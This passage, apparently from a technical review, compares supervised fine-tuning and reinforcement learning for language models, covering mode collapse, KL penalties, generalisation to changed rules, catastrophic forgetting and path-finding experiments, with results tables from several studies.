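Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the example with A and B, A is the anchor and still earns 1, while B earns $1 + \beta \ln 3$, which is about 1.0011 at $\beta = 0.001$. This small bonus changes the best policy from favoring A 3 to 1 to splitting evenly between A and B, because a weak penalty makes the best policy very sensitive to small differences in reward.

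In the simulations, MARA spread the policy's probability evenly over all the high-reward answers under both kinds of penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also report that MARA improved the variety and quality of outputs from language models and from chemical language models, which write molecules as text.

But the bonus hardly changes how training begins. It raises B's first gradient from 0.06 to 0.0601, compared with 0.18 for A, so B may still become rare before the bonus has much effect. If B no longer appears in the batch, it can't receive the bonus. MARA also measures rarity by the probability of the exact text, so an oddly worded version of A gets extra reward too. A correct final answer reached through nonsensical reasoning might get even more.

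### Models that cannot represent the ideal policy

Dymetman accepts the same formula but regards the reference model's ratio as the ideal. He considers rewards of 0 and 1, as in mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best penalised policy approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers, which he calls the *filtered model*. In the example, the filtered model gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time.

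A network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly. Keeping many correct answers in the right proportions requires coordinated choices throughout the text, which is harder than always giving one memorised answer. When the KL penalty is weak, a small loss of accuracy lowers the score more than a large loss of variety. A model that always gives A has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the base model, compared with 0.92 for the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.001$, this difference is worth only about 0.0003 of reward, so the model that always gives A scores higher than a mixture of A and B that is right 99.9% of the time.

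Dymetman uses sequences of three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, to demonstrate the problem. A sequence is correct if its first and last numbers match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The base model produced a correct sequence about 35% of the time. He then trained a bigram model, which generates each number based only on the one before it and so can't compare the last number with the first. He computed every gradient exactly rather than estimating it from samples.

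| $\beta$ | Most probable sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.05 | 000 at 99.3% |

The bigram model's limits explain the result at $\beta = 0.2$. The model chooses the last number based only on the middle one, so it can always be right only if each middle number goes with a single first number. It can then produce at most three correct sequences. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained model dropped.

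These limits do not explain why the model also dropped 111 and 222. A bigram model can produce all three sequences and always be correct by repeating the first number. That policy is closer to the base model than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every $\beta$, but gradient ascent evidently failed to find it. Dymetman also trained a model that uses both earlier numbers and can represent the filtered model, and it too collapsed when the penalty was weak. He attributes this to the steep gradient towards correct answers early in training.

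He proposes training toward the filtered model directly, using forward KL or a related divergence. The forward KL version is equivalent to SFT on correct answers sampled from the base model. In the toy problem, the bigram model closest to the filtered model by this measure was right only 39% of the time, little better than the base model. When a model can't represent the filtered model, it may therefore lose most of the gain in accuracy by keeping the variety of answers.

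### Answers that gain because they are common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of variety to the way RL multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. If every answer has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B$$

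where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the advantages. In the worked step, this is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. A more common answer gets a larger update, which makes it more common still.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and say the ratio grows exponentially. This overstates what happens when A and B earn equal rewards. Their advantages shrink towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, and in the worked example the ratio ends up growing roughly with the square root of training time. With a KL penalty, the ratio would eventually return to 3 to 1.

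It might take a very long time to return. When the model in the example is right 99% of the time and $\beta = 0.001$, the reward still pushes the probabilities of A and B apart about 44 times as fast as the penalty brings them together. If training stops there, B has lost most of its probability, although the best policy would give B a quarter of the time. The same process could explain why Dymetman's models collapsed further than necessary.

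In a test on a small grid, a policy trained with GRPO could reach two end points with equal rewards, A by 35 paths and B by 7. The policy reached both early in training but ended up at A nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus, so failure to discover B can't explain the result.

The remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In the example with A and B, dividing the rewards by the exact probabilities gives gradients of +0.4, +0.8 and −1.2. These are twice the gradients of SFT on equal numbers of A and B, so the correction makes RL behave like SFT on a balanced dataset.

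Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known set of valid answers. They measured what fraction of those answers appeared in samples from the trained model. FlowRL is another method that aims to produce answers in proportion to their rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
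| Rebuild 3D structures from a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Find logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

All three methods had a KL penalty towards the pre-trained model, so GRPO's outputs lost variety despite the penalty. The gains are large, but the gain on the causal task depends heavily on the settings. IPS-GRPO's result on that task ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and a lower limit on the estimated share, and the table gives the best result. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO barely beat the GRPO figure.

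On a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct molecules above a score of 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established RL method. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418.

The method counts identical outcomes, which is possible for graphs and molecules. If every rollout is a different poem, each one makes up the same share of its group and the correction has no effect. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outcomes, where exact repeats are rare.

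### What the three accounts have in common

According to all three accounts, RL can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when exploration does not fail, because a reward for correctness is the same whether the policy gives many correct answers or only one. They also agree that the usual weak KL penalty is not enough to prevent this loss. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same property of the reward and shifts the gradient among correct answers to make their probabilities more equal.

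Researchers disagree about whether RL should preserve the base model's ratio between correct answers. If the base model gives answer A 15 times as often as answer B, Dymetman would count a final ratio of 15 to 1 as complete success. GX-Chen and colleagues would count it as a lack of variety. Like Sinha and colleagues, they would aim for an even split.

A filtered model differs from the base model only in leaving out wrong answers, so it would solve at least as many problems in any number of attempts. Keeping the reference model's ratio therefore can't explain why pass@$k$ on mathematics problems drops below the base model's. The drop needs another cause, such as common answers gaining a larger lead during training, limits on what the network can represent, or interference between problems.

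### SFT on one answer per prompt

SFT favoured B in the worked step because the dataset contained B. Many datasets contain only one answer per prompt. If that answer is A, the SFT gradients are +0.7 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.6 for the wrong answer. SFT then lowers B's logit from the first step, while RL would raise it.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a set of competition problems, to measure the effect. They compared SFT on one reference solution per problem with GRPO and with their own method, TMS. TMS is a form of SFT in which three quarters of the training answers come from ten checkpoints saved during an earlier training run. It does not check whether those answers are correct.

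| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Entropy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| SFT on one solution per problem | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |
| TMS | 62.8% | 74.0% | 1.28 |

SFT and GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy on the first attempt, but with 100 attempts per problem, GRPO's solve rate was 7.9 percentage points higher. RL therefore kept more variety than SFT in this case. TMS matched GRPO's coverage using the supervised loss, so the lack of variety in the SFT training answers explains SFT's lower coverage better than the loss does.

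Entropy is the weaker evidence in this table. A MATH problem normally has one right final answer, so entropy mostly reflects how varied the wrong answers are, and it would fall in any model that became more accurate. It can't show whether a model is still able to solve a problem in several ways.

Khan and colleagues had probably also overtrained the SFT model. Its accuracy of 62.4% matches that of a Qwen2.5-1.5B checkpoint after 5,000 steps of SFT on MATH. In that run, the loss on unseen solutions was lowest at 1,000 steps and had more than doubled by 5,000. Stopping earlier might have preserved more variety, because even a dataset with one solution per problem can contain many approaches, and a model can learn that mixture before it starts to memorise each problem's solution. However, accuracy at 1,000 steps was only 56.5%.

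### The case of text-davinci-002

Narrow outputs can also mislead people about how a model was trained. In November 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published an essay on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave surprisingly uniform answers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, it strongly favoured 97. The essay's original title wrongly attributed this uniformity to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on human preferences supplies the reward.

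Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) originally attributed a model's narrow outputs to RLHF, but OpenAI had trained the model with SFT on highly rated samples. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this, and the essay dropped RLHF from its title. The essay's observations still stood, but as evidence of narrow outputs after SFT.

A later post by researchers at Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF might preserve entropy, but the formula for the best policy supports this only if the penalty is strong relative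 to the differences in reward.

Neither post can establish whether SFT or RL narrows a model more. OpenAI had disclosed little about the training, the two fine-tuned models may have differed in other ways, and the tests used only a few prompts. The researchers added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the post, gave an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was clearly the more repetitive of the two when writing poetry and kept rhyming when told not to. The commenter thought the test measured the wrong thing, because next-token entropy reflects choices of wording more than choices of subject or form. An earlier model, trained with RL to write positive text, had ended every story with a wedding party. Its next-token entropy could still have been normal, since there are many ways to word such a story.

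## Tasks on which reinforcement learning does better

SFT can teach one version of a task so thoroughly that the model fails on a slightly different version. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game and a navigation task whose rules changed after training. RL improved the model's performance under the changed rules, while SFT made it worse.

### New rules at test time

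In the card game, the model has to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The prompt states the rules. The jack, queen and king always counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time. For example, a king, 8, 4 and 2 add up to 24 under the training rule but 27 under the test rule, so the model has to find another expression, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. Its possible moves were compass directions in training and relative turns, such as "slightly left", at test time. Each task had a text version and an image version. In two more tests, the rules stayed the same as in training but the images changed, from black card suits to red ones in one test and from New York to cities around the world in the other.

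Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then spent equal computation on either more SFT or PPO:

| Task and change at test time | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, relative turns | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
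| Navigation from images, relative turns | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for the relative turns are per-step accuracy. Choosing at random among the few allowed moves would probably give more than 1.3%, so the SFT model was most likely still answering with compass directions.

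The training data could not teach the model to read the rule, because the rule never changed. A model that always counts a king as 10 gets the same training score as one that follows the prompt. The same ambiguity arises in Cruz and colleagues' experiments at $p = 0$, where two features always occurred together. The training signal did not favor the general solution more under RL than under SFT. RL may simply have done less damage than SFT to the model's existing ability to follow written rules.

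RL's advantage also depended on the setup, which let the model try again after a checking program commented on its answer. With ten such checks, RL raised the score under the new card values by 5.99 percentage points, but with one check it raised the score by only 0.48 points. The equal computing budgets may also have hurt SFT, since RL spends much of its computation generating rollouts, while SFT can use the same amount for many more updates on the same examples.

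All the RL runs that skipped the initial SFT failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker could not score. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rules when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT. That model kept applying the rule it had learned in training.

### Whether the algorithm or the data is responsible

Later work mostly accepts that RL generalised better in these tests but questions whether SFT has to do worse. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that read images, treats the gap as a problem with the training data and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples. It also notes that distillation can match or beat RL in some settings, as in DeepSeek's comparison.

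The model's starting point also limits the claim, as it did in Jin and colleagues' altered card game. Chu and colleagues' model had gone through SFT on the training rule before RL. If that SFT damaged the model's ability to follow other rules, some of RL's gain may come from repairing the damage.

Two studies measured *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Both included the fairer control, SFT on the model's own correct answers.

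### Old abilities after training on a new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL left a model's old abilities almost unchanged as accuracy on a new task rose, while SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing a substantial part of them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, so that a single run with a bad learning rate would not make SFT look worse than it is. SFT's loss of old abilities was largest after training on mathematics.

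Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and for RL they used GRPO. The table shows the gain on each new task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
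|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

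SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, and Qwen's performance on other tasks fell only modestly. On Countdown, however, GRPO did better on both measures. The models were already instruction-tuned, so they presumably solved enough puzzles at the start for RL to work.

With a lower learning rate, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

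### Training on the model's own samples

Both groups attribute RL's advantage to its use of samples from the current policy, and both tested other explanations. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, used without an advantage estimate. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO, but generally forgot a similarly small amount.

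Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current policy | yes | low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | current policy | no | low |
| SimPO | fixed dataset | yes | high |
| SFT | fixed dataset | no | high |

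REINFORCE with these rewards is the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled at every step. The supervised loss is therefore not the cause of forgetting.

The explanation is that the smallest change that makes a model always correct is to keep only its own correct answers, in their original proportions. The result is Dymetman's filtered model, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that is always correct has a smaller KL divergence from the base model. In the earlier example, where the correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, that divergence is 0.92, whereas SFT on a dataset that contains only B leads to a policy with a divergence of 2.30.

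They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient converges to the closest correct policy. In the example, RL drifts towards A instead. Even so, when the model is right 99% of the time, the divergence is only about 1.02, less than half that of the policy that gives only B.

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task from images of digits to test whether the distance from the base model matters more than the algorithm. The network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and it could name any even digit for an even one, so many different policies were fully correct. They measured forgetting on images of clothing, which the network had learned earlier.

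The KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the base model's answers, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. The researchers then calculated the labels that would make the network fully correct with the least change, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL.

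The relation is weaker in language models. It explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their smaller models and tasks. That correlation may be low partly because they combined very different tasks, since the divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times those on general knowledge. But even within a single task, a model with a larger divergence sometimes lost less elsewhere. After training on general knowledge, a Llama model with a divergence of 39.3 had lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while one with a divergence of 48.4 had lost 28.9.

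The result for the Llama model with the larger loss is also surprising because Chen and colleagues trained it with SFT on correct answers it had generated itself before training, which should have been the closest possible target. A likely explanation is that the dataset held at most five answers per prompt and the model went over them twice, so it could have memorized them and moved far from the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass, SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. It thus seems to matter more that the answers are fresh than that the model wrote them, and a developer can get most of the benefit without generating new ones at every step.

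### Why the same property causes failures

RL can reinforce only what the policy samples, so it stays close to the base model and has trouble learning solutions that the base model almost never produces.

The one-logit example makes this exact. If the base model is right with probability $p$, the filtered model has a KL divergence of

$$D = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

from it, and no policy that is always correct is closer. When $p$ is small, the training times derived earlier become approximately

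$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx e^{D}, \qquad T_{\text{SFT}} \approx D + 1$$

Lowering $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the distance, from 6.9 to 13.8. This roughly doubles the time SFT needs but squares the time RL needs.

RL therefore has little trouble finding a good solution close to the starting model, and it is then less likely than SFT to move the model to a distant one. When every good solution is far away, as with the passcode that the model never tried, a model that stays close to its starting point still gets the task wrong. SFT can reach a distant solution quickly, but it moves the model toward whichever solution is in the dataset, even if an equally good one is much closer.

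RL also protects old abilities less well when the new task is further from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for its old knowledge and one that training had to move onto a new target. RL moved the second curve and left the first mostly intact, while SFT reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, where 1 is complete overlap. As they moved the target further away, RL began to forget too. In a version with only one curve, which had to leave the old knowledge to reach the target, RL lost slightly more overlap than SFT (0.70 compared with 0.64). In the simulation, RL therefore had an advantage only when the model had a separate part to adapt to the new task.

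In these simulations, the score improved smoothly as RL got closer to the target, so RL always had a gradient to follow. With a right-or-wrong reward and a target that far away, RL could have had nothing to learn from.

Staying close to the starting model is less useful when that model is worse. Chu and colleagues' overtrained model could no longer follow a new card rule, and it still couldn't after RL.

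### Finding paths that the dataset omits

RL can still reach solutions that are missing from the SFT data if the model sometimes samples them. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a network of 100 nodes joined by one-way connections. The prompt gives a start and a destination, and the model has to write a valid path between them. Unlike the star-shaped graphs in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, the network stays the same and does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to learn the connections from training. Wang and colleagues trained a very small transformer on about a fifth of the possible pairs of start and destination, with ten random paths for each pair.

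They assume that the model chooses each step from the destination $t$ and the current node $j$ alone, which its attention patterns support. If $N_{t,j,k}$ counts how often the training paths to $t$ go from $j$ to $k$, the best SFT solution is

$$\pi(k \mid t, j) = \frac{N_{t,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{t,j,k'}}$$

SFT therefore learns which nodes occur together in the dataset. Suppose the training paths show that $j$ connects to $k$ and that $k$ leads to $t$, but no training path to $t$ passes through $j$. It follows that $j$ can reach $t$ through $k$, but the SFT loss is the same whatever the model does at $j$ on the way to $t$, so SFT doesn't train the model to make this inference.

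Wang and colleagues show that when the reward is 1 or 0, the policy gradient loss equals the SFT loss on the correct paths the model has just generated. Policy gradient's advantage comes from finding correct paths that the dataset lacked. When both methods started from the same model, policy gradient raised accuracy on new pairs, while further SFT on the old dataset steadily lowered it. This experiment again compares fresh data with repeated data as much as it compares the two methods.

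Policy gradient eventually solved all the training pairs but gave only one path for each. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A KL penalty kept more paths but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

Their proof shows that this loss of variety can occur even when no path is more common at the start. Suppose two next steps are both correct and equally likely. If the model samples one and takes an update of size 1, that step's probability rises to 73%. The model was equally likely to sample the other step, so the average over many runs stays at 50%, but each run has become less varied. Random sampling then pushes each run further towards one step or the other. The proof uses rewards without a baseline. Under GRPO, this particular drift would stop once every answer in a group was correct, because all the advantages would be zero.

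Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a form of RL that estimates the future reward of each possible step instead of directly raising the probability of successful answers. They used the model's logits as the estimates. Q-learning failed almost completely when they rewarded only a complete valid path, because the differences between the estimates for each step disappeared. It worked when they gave a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and subtracted 1 for each move along a connection that did not exist. The logits of all valid next steps then approach 1, regardless of which steps the model favoured at first. The logits of all other steps, except a direct move to the destination, end at 0 or −1.

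Q-learning kept several paths per pair and did much better than policy gradient on new pairs. But the comparison favoured Q-learning, because its reward identified each bad move, while policy gradient learned only whether the whole path was valid. The model also needs a low sampling temperature to turn Q-learning's estimates into reliable paths. If the 5 valid steps out of 100 have a logit of 1 and the others 0, ordinary sampling picks a valid step only about 12% of the time. Whether the method would work on a full-sized language model is unknown.

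### When judging is easier than producing

In practice, RL with a reward model learned from human preferences usually does better than training on the preferences directly, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it learned from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent sets of functions.

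Their explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good writer and so takes fewer examples to learn. For example, a judge of maze routes only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that produces routes has to pick the right turn at every junction. Once training has found a simple judge, RL only has to search the policies that this judge would rate highly, while direct training has to search all policies.

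Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training of Pythia models to summarise internet posts. Both conditions used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one. In the offline condition, people had chosen the preferred summary in each pair. In the online condition, the model being trained generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human choices selected the best and the worst as the pair. Across datasets of different sizes, the win rate judged by GPT-4o was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with online training.

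If the explanation is right, this advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which take almost no planning, and online training added about one point at most. In the second, they scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, and online training added nothing. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it.

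This evidence bears only indirectly on SFT versus RL, because both conditions used DPO after SFT and neither used SFT alone on worked answers. The two-word test also took its preferences from GPT-4o instead of people, so the source of the preferences changed along with the difficulty of writing. Still, the idea that RL helps when answers are easier to check than to produce fits several other results. Checking a Countdown solution takes simple arithmetic while finding one takes a search, and GRPO gained far more than SFT on that task. A judge that knows an arbitrary six-digit code could just write it down, so RL has no advantage there.

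Even when outputs are easy to judge, reinforcement learning needs the policy to produce some that are better than others. Among 25 summaries of a post, one is nearly always better than another, so Swamy and colleagues' method had something to learn from. A path through one of Prakash and Buvanesh's hard graphs is also much easier to check than to find, but every path their model wrote was wrong, so there was no correct path to reward.
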